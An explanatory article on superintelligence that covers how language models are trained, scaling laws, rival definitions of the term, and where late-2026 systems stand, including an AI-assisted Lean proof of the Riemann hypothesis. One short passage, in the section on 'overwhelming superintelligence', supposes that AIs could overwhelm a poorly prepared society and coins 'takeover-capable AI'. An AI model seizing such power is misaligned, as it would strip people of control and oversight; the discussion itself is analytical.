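# Superintelligence and the Claim That AI Progress Is Accelerating

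## How are AI models trained, and what makes them better?

Superintelligence usually means artificial intelligence that greatly exceeds the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Forecasts of its arrival range from a few years to several decades. Much of the disagreement is about whether AI progress is accelerating, and whether it can continue once developers have used up the text that humans have written. The answers depend on how developers build these systems and what has made each generation better than the last.

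The AI systems discussed here are mostly large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. A language model is a neural network, a long sequence of arithmetic whose results depend on billions of adjustable numbers called parameters, or weights. These numbers start out random, and training adjusts them a little at a time until the network does something useful.

### Predicting the next token

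In pretraining, the first stage of training, a model learns to predict text. A separate program, the tokenizer, cuts the text into tokens, which are whole words or parts of words from a fixed vocabulary. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) used a tokenizer with a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens to split about 16.2 billion words of web text into 22.9 billion tokens, or roughly 1.4 per word.

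The model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary based on the text so far. After "The capital of France is", a decent model puts most of the probability on "Paris" and spreads the rest over thousands of alternatives. The training program compares this prediction with the actual next token, calculates how each parameter contributed to the error, and adjusts each one slightly to make that token more likely. It repeats this for trillions of tokens. People don't have to grade the predictions because the text already contains the right answers.

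Training a model to predict text rewards whatever skills the text calls for. A model that can add will predict what follows "417 + 288 =" better than one that can't, and skill in math or programming helps a model predict the next line of a proof or a computer program.

### Loss and perplexity

Loss is the standard measure of how bad the predictions are. For a single token, it is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct token. The loss on a text is the average over all its tokens, measured in nats. Researchers usually compute it on text kept out of training, so a model can't score well by memorizing.

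If a model gives the correct token a probability of 1/2 every time, its loss is −ln(1/2) ≈ 0.69 nats. Perplexity is e raised to the loss, which here gives 2, the same uncertainty as a choice between two equally likely tokens. A model that gave equal probability to every token in a vocabulary of 50,257 would have a perplexity of 50,257 and a loss of about 10.8. Confident mistakes raise the loss sharply. A model that gives the correct token a probability of 0.9 one time and 0.1 the next has an average loss of 1.20 and a perplexity of 3.3, although its average probability is still 1/2.

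Loss and "log-perplexity" are therefore the same number. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), OpenAI proposed it as a shared measure for developers and published its own figures as a start. No model can reach a perfect score of 0, because text is partly unpredictable, and OpenAI concedes that it doesn't know the lowest achievable score. Scores are also hard to compare between companies because, as Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, they vary with the tokenizer and dataset. If a tokenizer cuts text into longer pieces, the model has fewer tokens to predict but each is harder, so the loss per token rises even if the model is no worse.

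### Scaling laws

Developers have four broad ways to improve a model. They can use more training compute (the number of arithmetic operations in training, counted in FLOP), obtain more or better data, find better algorithms, or let the finished model do more computation when it answers. For most of the period since 2020, increasing training compute has been the main method. *Trends in AI*, a dashboard from the research group Epoch AI, puts the growth in training compute for frontier language models at five times a year.

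The case for spending that much came from a pattern that Kaplan and colleagues found in 2020. They trained many models, the largest with 1.5 billion parameters, and loss fell along a power law as they increased model size, data or compute, so long as the other factors didn't limit it. Under a power law, each doubling of an input multiplies the loss by the same factor, which was about 0.95 for parameters. By their fitted exponent, ten times the compute cut the loss by about 11%. The improvements were small but very regular over more than seven orders of magnitude, and details such as the network's depth and width hardly mattered.

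A developer with a fixed budget then has to choose between a larger model and more text. Training takes about 6 operations per parameter per token, so compute is roughly C = 6ND, where N is the number of parameters and D the number of tokens. Kaplan and colleagues advised using most of any extra compute to make the model larger. With ten times the compute, they recommended a model about 5.5 times larger, trained on only 1.8 times as many tokens. Developers largely followed this advice. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and Gopher, from Google's DeepMind, had 280 billion, but both were trained on about 300 billion tokens.

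### The Chinchilla rule

That advice turned out to be wrong. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models and looked for the best split directly. In the version that is easiest to picture, they fixed nine compute budgets and trained models of many sizes at each, giving the small ones more tokens and the large ones fewer. At every budget the final loss traced a valley, and the bottom of the valley marked the best size. They also fitted a formula to their results:

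$$L = E + \frac{A}{N^{a}} + \frac{B}{D^{b}}$$

L is the loss, and E is the loss that even an ideal predictor would have because text is partly unpredictable. The term with N is the loss added by having a finite model, and the term with D is the loss added by training on a finite amount of text. A, B, a and b are fitted constants. The N term shrinks as the model grows and the D term shrinks as the amount of text grows, but increasing one can't fully make up for a shortage of the other.

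To test the result, they trained Chinchilla with about the same compute as Gopher, but with a quarter of the parameters and more than four times as many tokens. The table applies the formula to both models, using corrected constants later published in *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024): E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, B = 2085.43, a = 0.3478, b = 0.3658. The table shows more digits than the precision of the fit justifies so that the columns add up.

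| | Gopher | Chinchilla |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters (N) | 280 billion | 70 billion |
| Training tokens (D) | 300 billion | 1.4 trillion |
| Floor | 1.8172 | 1.8172 |
| Penalty for finite size | 0.0503 | 0.0815 |
| Penalty for finite data | 0.1321 | 0.0752 |
| Loss from the formula | 1.9996 | 1.9739 |
| Measured score on MMLU, an exam-style test | 60.0% | 67.6% |

Gopher had plenty of parameters but too little text. Under the formula, the best split is where 1% more parameters and 1% more tokens would lower the loss by the same amount, or where aA/N^a equals bB/D^b. For Gopher, the first term is 0.018 and the second is 0.048, so adding text would have lowered the loss nearly three times as much as adding the same percentage of parameters. For Chinchilla, both terms are about 0.028, so its split was close to the best.

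Because the two exponents are nearly equal and compute is proportional to the product of N and D, the best N and the best D each grow roughly with the square root of compute, so a hundred times the compute calls for about ten times the text. Hoffmann and colleagues projected 21.2 trillion tokens for a model with 1 trillion parameters and 216.2 trillion for one with 10 trillion. If developers had followed the rule exactly while compute grew fivefold a year, their need for text would have grown about 2.2-fold a year. If the stock of text is fixed, adding hardware can reduce the loss only so far. By the corrected formula, a model with infinitely many parameters trained on Chinchilla's 1.4 trillion tokens would still have a loss of about 1.89.

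Hoffmann and colleagues attribute the earlier work's error mainly to the learning rate, which controls how big each correction is and should shrink as a training run nears its end. Kaplan and colleagues used one schedule for all their runs, so the losses they read off partway through made shorter training look less effective than it is. Most of their models were also very small.

The 2022 paper also had an error. Besiroglu and colleagues recovered the data from one of its charts, refitted the formula, and found that the published constants implied about 70 tokens per parameter, though Chinchilla had used 20. One of the paper's lead authors later confirmed that the fitting program had stopped too early. The corrected fit gives about 20, which has become the usual rule of thumb, and *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) also found the guidance robust. The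 individual constants are less reliable. The correction moved the floor from 1.69 to 1.82, and *(Mis)Fitting* (2025), a survey of more than 50 papers on scaling laws, found that ordinary choices about set-up and curve fitting can change the conclusions. It seems safe to conclude that data and size should grow together, but not to use such a formula to judge how close today's models are to the floor.

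In practice, developers now train on well over 20 tokens per parameter. A smaller model costs less each time someone uses it, and *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that developers deliberately "overtrain" small models to get that saving. They therefore need more text than the rule alone would suggest.

### Better algorithms and better data

Algorithmic improvements let developers reach the same performance with less compute. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) estimated that the compute needed for a given level of performance halves roughly every eight months. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of about a tenfold reduction per year when later training stages are included, with an 80% interval from twofold to fiftyfold.

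Much of this progress may come from only a couple of ideas. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes 72% of the measured gain, on a logarithmic scale and at 2023 levels of compute, to the replacement of an older network design, the LSTM, by the Transformer, which nearly all current language models use. The Chinchilla rebalancing explains most of the rest. The Transformer's advantage also grows with scale: Epoch AI reports that it saved a factor of 6.3 at 10^15 FLOP and 26 at 3 × 10^16. So a company that merely bought more chips would appear to be making algorithmic progress. (The experiments stopped near 10^18 FLOP and the headline result extrapolates to 10^23, so some caution is in order.)

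Epoch AI suspects that data quality is another factor. Developers have moved from raw web pages to filtered text and to synthetic data, which models write or transform. It is hard to separate the effects of better algorithms from those of better data by comparing compute with performance.

### From base model to assistant

Pretraining takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 independent experts. It produces a base model, which does little more than continue text. If it is given a question, it may well respond with more questions, as though continuing an exam paper.

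Developers then fine-tune the model by training it further on a much smaller set of chosen examples, such as good answers to users' requests. Next comes reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model attempts tasks and training makes the attempts that earn reward more likely. The reward may come from human preferences, where people compare answers and training favours the kind they like. It may instead come from an automatic check, if the task is a mathematics problem with a known answer or a program that has to pass tests. With an automatic check, the model can try a problem many times and learn from the tries that worked, without a human-written solution.

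OpenAI describes pretraining as the step that creates a model's abilities and the later steps as ways to draw them out, though it acknowledges that this is a simplification. The boundaries between the steps blur. Anthropic's system card for *Claude Fable 5*, a model it released in June 2026, lists public internet text, public and private datasets, and synthetic data among the training material.

### Reasoning models

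On September 12, 2024, OpenAI announced o1, the first of what people now call reasoning models. These models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. The safety report illustrates the difference with a riddle about something dark in the morning that lives up high until it is ground and stays dry until it is drowned. A model without reasoning answers "a sugar cube" and then defends it. A reasoning model checks a pencil, coffee beans and a candle against each clue and settles on the coffee bean.

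The network does a full pass of arithmetic for every token it produces, so an answer with 10,000 tokens of reasoning takes roughly a hundred times as much computation as one with 100. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) reports that o1's accuracy rose steadily both with more RL during training and with more thinking time afterwards. On the 2024 AIME, a hard American mathematics contest for high-school students, the older GPT-4o solved 12% of the problems on average, while o1 solved 74% with one attempt at each. Taking the most common answer among 64 attempts raised o1's score to 83%, and using a learned scoring function to choose among 1,000 attempts raised it to 93%.

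It is hard to say how much any one ingredient contributed to the jump. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* notes that heavier RL, more computation at answering time and written reasoning all arrived within a few months of one another. Pretraining loss doesn't properly capture any of these changes. OpenAI acknowledges that chain-of-thought reasoning does not change perplexity, even though it greatly increases what a model can do.

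### Benchmarks

Researchers compare finished models using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a fixed scoring method. MMLU, the test in the table above, has exam-like questions in 57 subjects. Random guessing earns 25%, and human experts average about 90%. GPT-3 scored 43.9% and Chinchilla 67.6%, already above the 63.4% that a panel of forecasters had expected for June 2023. By September 2024, o1 had reached 90.8%. When scores are this high, researchers can no longer use the test to distinguish good models from better ones, and OpenAI said the same at the time about two popular mathematics benchmarks.

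Scores can also overstate a model's ability. If the questions have leaked into the training data, a model may be recalling answers. The safety report also describes an "evaluation gap", in which systems do well on tests but worse in real work, where tasks are longer and messier. Partly for these reasons, newer measures either merge many benchmarks into one scale, as the Epoch Capabilities Index does, or track the length of the tasks a model can complete.

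## What does "superintelligence" mean?

Superintelligence usually means AI that far surpasses people at nearly everything. People haven't agreed on how far ahead it must be, on which tasks, or compared with which people, so two forecasters who give the same date may expect quite different machines. Some prominent speakers also use the word for AI that falls well short of the usual meaning.

### Good and Bostrom

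The idea goes back to I. J. Good, a statistician who had worked on wartime codebreaking with Alan Turing. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1966) defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever", a definition that Vernor Vinge's essay *Technological Singularity* quotes in full. Good's paper opens by claiming that human survival depends on building such a machine early.

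Under Good's definition, an ultraintelligent machine must be far better than the cleverest person at all intellectual activities. Good needed "all" to argue that, because designing machines is one of these activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design better ones.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (1998), in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, defined "superintelligence", the term that stuck, as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field". He counted social skills and wisdom among these fields, as well as creativity in science. The definition leaves open whether the intellect is conscious and whether it is a computer, a network of computers, cultured brain tissue or something else.

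Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* gives a slightly looser definition, in which a superintelligence "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest". *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) reproduces it alongside rival definitions. It omits the word "best", and "of interest" leaves some room to argue about which domains count. Bostrom called the definition tentative, but most later writers start from it.

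### Speed, collective and quality superintelligence

The book also distinguishes three kinds of superintelligence, summarized in *Superintelligence 5*, a 2014 reading guide to the relevant chapter. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind can do, but much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds that work together, and it improves when it gains members or organizes them better. A quality superintelligence can do intellectual work that people in practice can't do at all, much as people can do things that other animals can't. EA Forum's *Quality superintelligence* adds that a quality superintelligence must think at least as fast as a person.

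Speeding up a mind and adding more minds have different effects. In the reading guide's example, someone who works ten times faster finds a fact on the internet ten times sooner, but ten people searching at once find it only a little sooner than one would. A group gains most when its members can work on separate parts of a task at the same time, and even then they lose time communicating. The guide concludes that a comparable fast mind can do anything a group can do, at least as well. Its best counterexample is that groups bring varied knowledge and approaches, though a single fast mind could also try several approaches in turn.

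The computer scientist Yorick Wilks (2019) objects to counting speed at all. He argues that a program might be superintelligent because it has a very large memory with efficient and reliable retrieval, whereas anyone can get more raw speed by adding parallel hardware. His objection has some merit, since speeding up a mind that can't follow a proof may only get it to the wrong answer sooner. But speed matters a great deal for work that a competent person could finish given enough time, because a system that does a century of such work in a year has an ability that no person has.

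Bostrom argues that the forms of superintelligence differ in what they can do directly but not in what they can eventually bring about, because each could develop the others. That may be true in the long run, but it doesn't help much with a forecast for a particular year, because a fast system may not have built a better one by then.

### Later definitions

*Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2023) proposes a scale to replace phrases like "greatly exceeds". It rates an AI on performance, meaning how well it does a task compared with people, and on generality, meaning how wide a range of tasks it does that well. A "Competent" system reaches at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults, an "Expert" system the 90th and an "Exceptional" system the 99th. "Superhuman", the top level, means outperforming 100%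 of humans. For each task, the AI is compared only with people who have the skill, so its written English is compared with that of literate, fluent adults. A system that is superhuman across a wide range of non-physical tasks is an artificial superintelligence, or ASI.

This definition doesn't specify a margin, so narrowly outperforming the world's best is enough. The standard is still demanding because nobody is the world's best at everything. An AI that only tied with the leading specialist in every field would already have a wider range of ability than anyone who has ever lived. Morris and colleagues also suggest that an ASI might do things people can't do at all, such as communicate with animals.

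The most widely signed definition of superintelligence is AI that "can significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". It appears in the introductory paragraph of the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, from October 2025, which has more than 71,000 signatures. The statement calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that developers can do it safely and controllably, and strong public support.

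"All humans" here could mean each person taken separately, as in Morris and colleagues' scale, or everyone working together, which is a stronger standard. Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT and a co-founder of the institute, gave an example of the stronger kind in a September 2026 CBS News article, *Humans are "close to being outsmarted" by superintelligence, AI expert says*. He said that an AI, or a massive cluster of AIs, smarter than all 8 billion people together "would certainly count". His example is a clear case of superintelligence, but it doesn't imply that a less capable AI would fail to qualify.

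*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), from another Google DeepMind group, gives the most detailed recent definition. It requires a system to outperform large groups of human experts on virtually all tasks. As a rough guide, it suggests a group of tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts, about the size of a research field or a large corporation, working on a single problem for ten years. The AI should reliably beat them in perhaps a tenth of the time or less.

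They chose groups because a single AI may run as millions of instances at once, and it is hard to say whether that is an individual or a collective. They also limited the experts to 2010 technology. Without a limit, the human standard would keep rising as tools improved, and in the extreme case people could match a superintelligence at any task by building one and asking it.

Genewein and colleagues considered another test, "human obsolescence", under which an AI is superintelligent when it does no better with human help than alone. This test avoids having to choose a date, but it may be much harder to pass, because people with good AI tools may be able to contribute for a long time. They also thought the name misleading, because even if people could add nothing to the thinking, someone would still have to direct the system towards results that people want.

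### The difference from AGI

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, usually means AI that roughly matches people across most cognitive tasks. Superintelligence means AI that exceeds them. The boundary is unclear because definitions differ on which people to compare AI with.

Genewein and colleagues put AGI at the level of the median person on most cognitive tasks. *A Definition of AGI* defines it as matching the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. OpenAI's charter describes AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Morris and colleagues place that definition at their Exceptional level, since replacing skilled workers takes more than average skill. *Keep the Future Human* (2023), an essay by the physicist Anthony Aguirre, distinguishes a weak AGI, at about the average human level, from a "full" AGI, which does roughly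 all human intellectual work at or beyond expert level. In the essay, superintelligence starts with feats that no group of people could manage. The essay suggests that this would require, at a minimum, many AGIs that are each well above the best human expert, run at 100 times human speed and coordinate extremely well.

So writers may disagree about whether the same system is full AGI or superintelligence. Genewein and colleagues acknowledge this overlap. They say that a system at expert level in a broad set of tasks, but not above it, would arguably be a form of superintelligence, somewhere between their own definitions of AGI and ASI.

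The terms can also matter commercially. Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence* notes that AGI was the stated purpose of Microsoft's $1 billion investment in OpenAI in 2019. According to press reports in December 2024, the two companies had agreed that OpenAI would achieve AGI only when it developed systems that could generate at least $100 billion in profits. An AI could pass that test by being very good at a few lucrative tasks, while one that matched people at everything could fail if competition kept prices low.

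### How AI companies use the word

In May 2023 Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, then three of OpenAI's leaders, wrote about governing superintelligence, by which they meant systems dramatically more capable than AGI. Their concrete description was more modest: AI that exceeds expert skill in most domains and does as much productive work as one of the largest corporations. Altman has at times set a lower bar. In June 2025 he said on OpenAI's podcast that a system would almost by definition be superintelligent if it could discover new science by itself or greatly help people discover it. A very good research tool could meet the second condition even if it could do nothing else.

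OpenAI's formal scale of progress towards AGI doesn't settle what "superintelligence" means. Fortune (2024) described the scale's five tiers, which include AI that can do the work of an organization, and asked where superintelligence was supposed to fit.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, prefers the term "powerful AI". His 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* includes the number of copies in its definition. It describes a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, able to run as millions of copies at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed, and calls this a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". Lockwood, whose website collects such statements, quotes two other descriptions from Amodei: in January 2025, AI that is "smarter than almost all humans at almost all things", and in 2026, AI that could do most or all jobs. These descriptions are not equivalent.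 A system that beat 99% of chemists at chemistry and 99% of lawyers at law would be smarter than almost all humans at both, but it could still lose to every Nobel laureate in chemistry.

Other companies add an adjective to the term. Mark Zuckerberg's "personal superintelligence", which Meta announced in July 2025, is an AI that helps each user pursue their own goals. This definition describes who would benefit but gives little detail about how capable the system must be. Microsoft AI's *Towards Humanist Superintelligence* calls for advanced AI that serves people and stays within limits. One of its examples is "medical superintelligence", which covers a single field. The post also acknowledges that nobody knows how to contain a system designed to keep getting smarter than its makers. "Humanist" limits the AI's behavior and purpose, so an AI could meet Bostrom's definition without meeting Microsoft's.

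Safe Superintelligence Inc., which Sutskever co-founded in 2024 after leaving OpenAI, announced that its one goal and only product was a safe superintelligence, but did not say how capable a system must be to qualify. In a November 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Sutskever described the aim as a mind that can learn to do any job, rather than one that already knows how. Such a system might do badly on its first day in most jobs, so a test of what it can do at launch would not measure its ability to learn them.

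Patel's own standard is AI "at least as good as the best human experts in every field". Matching the experts is enough, so this standard is weaker than the usual meaning of superintelligence. A single system that met it would still be far more capable than any person.

### Four choices

Definitions of superintelligence differ mainly on four points: which people the AI has to outperform, at which tasks, by how much, and whether many copies count as one system. The table compares the wording of the main definitions on these points. "Open" means the wording doesn't specify an answer.

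| Definition | Compared with | Tasks | Margin | One system or many |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | The cleverest person | All intellectual activities | Far | One machine |
| Bostrom, 1998 | The best human brains | Practically every field | Much smarter | Either, if it forms one intellect |
| Bostrom, 2014 | Humans | Virtually all domains of interest | Great | Either |
| Morris and colleagues | Every skilled person | A wide range of non-physical tasks | Any | Open |
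| Future of Life Institute | All humans | Essentially all cognitive tasks | Significant | Open |
| Tegmark's example, CBS News | All 8 billion people together | Open | Open | Either |
| Genewein and colleagues | Tens of thousands of coordinated experts | Virtually all | Reliable win, about ten times faster | Either |
| Altman, 2025 | Open | Scientific discovery | Open | Open |
| Amodei's "powerful AI" | A Nobel Prize winner | Most relevant fields | Smarter | Millions of copies |
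| Patel | The best expert in each field | Every field | None | Open |

The choice of which people to compare the AI with probably matters most. Replacing the best individual with a research field of 30,000 people changes what the AI has to do far more than replacing "significantly" with "greatly" does. Thousands of specialists divide up the work of studying the genome, the climate and the particles of matter because no individual could do it alone.

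Morris and colleagues leave open which tasks to include, what share of them a system must pass (they expect it to be very high but below 100%), and whether the people in the comparison may use tools, including AI tools. They don't require physical skills, but they do want tests of whether a system can learn new skills and recognize when to ask for help. Salim (2024), in *What is AI superintelligence?*, notes that some researchers have also proposed requiring open-endedness, meaning that the system must keep producing things that people find both new and possible to learn from. A fixed list of tasks can't really test for that.

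### Four test cases

The chess program Stockfish is far better than any human at chess, but it can't do anything else. Morris and colleagues call it superhuman narrow AI, and none of the general definitions in the table would include it. Salim's broad definition, "anything more intelligent than humans", might include it, depending on what intelligence means. Combining narrow systems doesn't obviously produce general superintelligence either. A thousand programs that each excel at one task might cover a great deal of human work, but something would still have to choose the right program for each new problem and handle the problems that none of them could.

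Suppose a million copies of an AI are each as able as a decent human engineer and work 100 times faster. Together they do 100 million engineer-years of work in a year. If we take 30,000 experts working for ten years, Genewein and colleagues' yardstick comes to 300,000 person-years. The copies would finish that in about 26 hours if the work divided perfectly. If none of it could run in parallel, a single copy would need about five weeks to do ten years of thinking.

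This system easily passes a test based on the amount of labor. Whether it passes one based on quality depends on whether a lot of competent work adds up to brilliant work. Commenters on the 2014 reading guide disagreed about this. One pointed out that there are far more trained composers today than in eighteenth-century Vienna, but not a thousand Mozarts, and argued that adding scientists has brought little extra progress because science is badly organized. Another, who had worked on the material graphene, replied that the easy discoveries are made first. The early graphene experiment that won a Nobel Prize was fairly simple, but within years a publishable result required a stack of delicate layers that was extremely hard to make. On this view, more researchers do help, but the problems get harder at the same time.

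The million engineers would count as a speed superintelligence in Bostrom's sense if they have the full range of ordinary human abilities. They would probably fail Good's test, because it isn't obvious that any amount of competent engineering surpasses the work of the best poet or mathematician. They are numerous enough to be Amodei's "country of geniuses", but not capable enough.

A large aircraft manufacturer can design an airliner, which no individual can do. But Bostrom ruled out companies as superintelligences in 1998, along with the scientific community, because they are not intellects and do worse than a single brain in many fields. For example, he pointed out that you can't have a real-time conversation with "the scientific community". The reading guide similarly notes that when someone shoplifts from a chain store, an employee can step in at once, but the organization as a whole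 contributes only procedures it worked out months or years earlier.

AISafety.info calls corporations superintelligent only in a limited sense. Bostrom's 2014 definition of collective superintelligence excludes them. According to the EA Forum's *Collective superintelligence*, the definition requires a group to vastly outstrip "any current cognitive system" across many very general domains, and a company that exists today can't vastly outstrip itself. Genewein and colleagues' definition requires an AI to outperform companies, so an AI that was only as good as a large company would not be superintelligent, even though it would be far better than any individual at building an airliner.

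An AI could beat every expert at physics, chemistry and biology but fail at managing a small shop because it orders too much stock, lets customers talk it into absurd discounts and forgets a supplier's deadline. These are cognitive failures, so the AI would not meet any definition that requires superiority in virtually all domains, and Bostrom's 1998 version explicitly includes social skills. The AI would meet Altman's 2025 description. Amodei's "most relevant fields" is harder to apply because it depends on whether shopkeeping is relevant.

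This is the most realistic of the four cases, since AI ability is uneven. OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* says that AI systems can outperform the smartest people in some of the hardest intellectual competitions but are still "spikey", with serious weaknesses. Under a strict definition, the AI would not be superintelligent until it could run the shop, even if it were discovering new drugs and materials faster than every laboratory in the world. That definition would miss something important by keeping such an AI in the same category as a chess engine.

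### One forecast, different verdicts

Suppose someone predicts superintelligence by the end of 2030. At that point, the best AI matches the leading human specialist in every field of mental work and is clearly better in mathematics, programming and the natural sciences. It runs as a million copies at 50 times human speed. But large, well-organized groups of experts still do better than the AI on the hardest problems in many other fields.

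The forecast is correct by Patel's standard, because parity with the best experts is enough. It is also correct for Amodei's "powerful AI", and by Altman's 2025 description it probably came true some years early. It is wrong on Morris and colleagues' scale, because in most fields the AI only ties with the best people. It is also wrong by the Future of Life Institute's definition on either reading of "all humans", since a tie is not a significant win, and by Genewein and colleagues' definition, because the groups still win too often. The AI doesn't meet Bostrom's 1998 definition, because it doesn't greatly exceed the best people in most fields, but it is what he calls a speed superintelligence, because it does what a human mind can do much faster.

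Suppose the AI then overtakes the large groups in 2036. A forecaster who predicted superintelligence in 2030 and one who predicted it in 2036 could have agreed about every event in between and only defined the word differently. The definition almost always matters, but it doesn't for Good's prediction. He thought it more likely than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century, which was wrong under any of these definitions.

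### Objections to the term

**Vagueness.** No definition in the table comes with a test that anyone could run tomorrow. Genewein and colleagues accept this for their own, and reply that the exact threshold isn't important if intelligence is a continuum and superintelligence lies a long way above AGI. To give the continuum a formal basis they refer to a measure by Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, two of the paper's co-authors:

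$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V_{\mu}^{\pi}$$

Here π is the system, μ runs over every task that a computer could in principle pose, and V is the system's expected reward on the task. K is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the task. Simpler tasks count for more, and a task that takes ten more bits to describe gets about a thousandth of the weight. No real machine can reach the measure's theoretical maximum.

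Nobody can calculate an actual AI's score, because there are infinitely many tasks and no general method for finding K. The formula still shows that "more intelligent across all tasks" can have a precise meaning. But governments and forecasters can't use it to determine when an AI has crossed the threshold, which matters a great deal for a law or a bet. Scientific American's *Are We Seeing the First Steps Toward AI Superintelligence?* suggests that the label matters less than whether a system can reliably redesign and upgrade itself. That ability is easier to observe, but it differs from being more intelligent across all tasks, since an AI might be very good at improving AI and poor at diplomacy.

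Talk of machines "smarter" than people seems to assume that intelligence is a single thing, like height. People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others. Statisticians summarize this pattern as a general factor called g, and psychologists have argued for a century over how to interpret it. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) observes that AI researchers have been arguing in parallel about general intelligence in machines, largely without reference to the human research. One critic of Bostrom's book complains that it hardly discusses what intelligence is and uses several different conceptions of it.

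Some frameworks don't assume that intelligence lies on a single scale. Morris and colleagues separate performance from generality, and *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), also from Google DeepMind, describes their framework as treating intelligence as continuous and multidimensional. A single scale is also unnecessary if an AI does better than every person at each task, because it then ranks higher however the tasks are weighted. If it does better at only "nearly all" tasks, someone could still rank it lower by putting almost all the weight on the exceptions. The objection is therefore weak against Good's definition but strong against claims about uneven systems. Whether the scientist that can't run a shop is "smarter than humans" depends on the weights, and there may be no correct answer.

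The word "superintelligence" is useful to companies for promotion. Meta named a division Meta Superintelligence Labs, and investors valued Safe Superintelligence Inc. at $30 billion in early 2025, when it had no product. If a company can call a product superintelligent because it excels at one thing, or promise superintelligence without saying how to recognize it, the word is mainly advertising. "AGI" has a similar problem, and Altman has called it "not a super-useful term", according to Lockwood.

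The reply to the charge that "superintelligence" is a marketing term is that the concept is decades older than the companies, and that people who want to stop them, such as the signatories of the 2025 statement, use it too. Opponents also have difficulty with the definition, though, because a ban needs to specify what it bans. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have proposed a Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in the US Congress, which partly avoids the problem by defining precursors, such as recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better successors.

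### "Overwhelming superintelligence"

Some writers on AI risk have given up on defending the word "superintelligence" and instead propose "overwhelming superintelligence" for AI so far beyond humanity as a whole that people could not hope to outthink it unless they first became much more intelligent themselves. They expect that many systems in the coming years will be superhuman in some ways and not others, and that people will call these systems "superintelligence". A clumsier phrase, they argue, is less likely to drift in meaning because nobody will use it casually.

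One participant in the same discussion asks why researchers are abandoning the word "superintelligence" so quickly when established definitions, such as Bostrom's, already set a high standard. Another agrees that the plain word has the right connotation, since Superman is not just slightly stronger than the strongest man, but thinks marketers are steadily taking it over and accepts that researchers need a separate term.

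A more substantial criticism is that whether an AI is "overwhelming" depends only partly on its intelligence, and also on the world around it. Individual people have taken over countries without being much cleverer than everyone they defeated. Many moderately superhuman AIs might overwhelm a society with weak computer security but fail against one that had prepared. One participant therefore suggested the term "takeover-capable AI", which names the danger directly without specifying how intelligent a system must be to pose it.

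## How do today's systems compare with these definitions?

No AI system that outsiders could test in early December 2026 is superintelligent in the usual sense. The best ones have settled mathematical problems that everyone who had tried them failed to solve, but they still do worse than a good employee at ordinary research work. They look a lot like the hypothetical AI that outperforms every scientist but can't run a shop.

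### Mathematics and physics

On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude, the company's AI. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, is that all zeros of the zeta function lie on a single line, apart from some well-understood exceptions. These zeros determine how the prime numbers are distributed. The hypothesis implies that the standard estimate for the number of primes below x is never wrong by much more than the square root of x. For example, there are about 1.1 × 10^38 primes below 10^40, and the estimate must be within 4 × 10^20 of the exact count.

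Alpöge released 17 million lines of code instead of a conventional paper. The code is in Lean, a programming language for stating theorems and writing proofs that a computer can check. A small part of Lean, the kernel, confirms that every step follows from the axioms or from earlier steps. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof a day later on the basis of four checks. Experts had already vetted the statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of definitions and theorems. Dozens of people compiled the code without errors and got the same output. Two independent programs confirmed that the code proved exactly Mathlib's statement, since a valid proof of something slightly weaker wouldn't prove the hypothesis. Several proof checkers also accepted the proof, and two of these come with a formal proof, relative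 to set theory, that they can't accept a false proof.

*Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Andrew Sutherland, MIT, 2026) records that all 175,187 modules of the code compiled and that the main theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms. Lean has had bugs, but a bug in one version of the kernel is unlikely to turn up in another version written in a different language, according to *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* (Hindustan Times).

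It is less clear how to divide the credit. Alpöge wrote that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line" and that he was presenting the argument before he had mastered the mathematics around it, according to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic's Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). But he also describes a long collaboration. menow.fr's *Claude face à Riemann* cautions that the proof doesn't show that the public version of Claude would produce one if simply asked.

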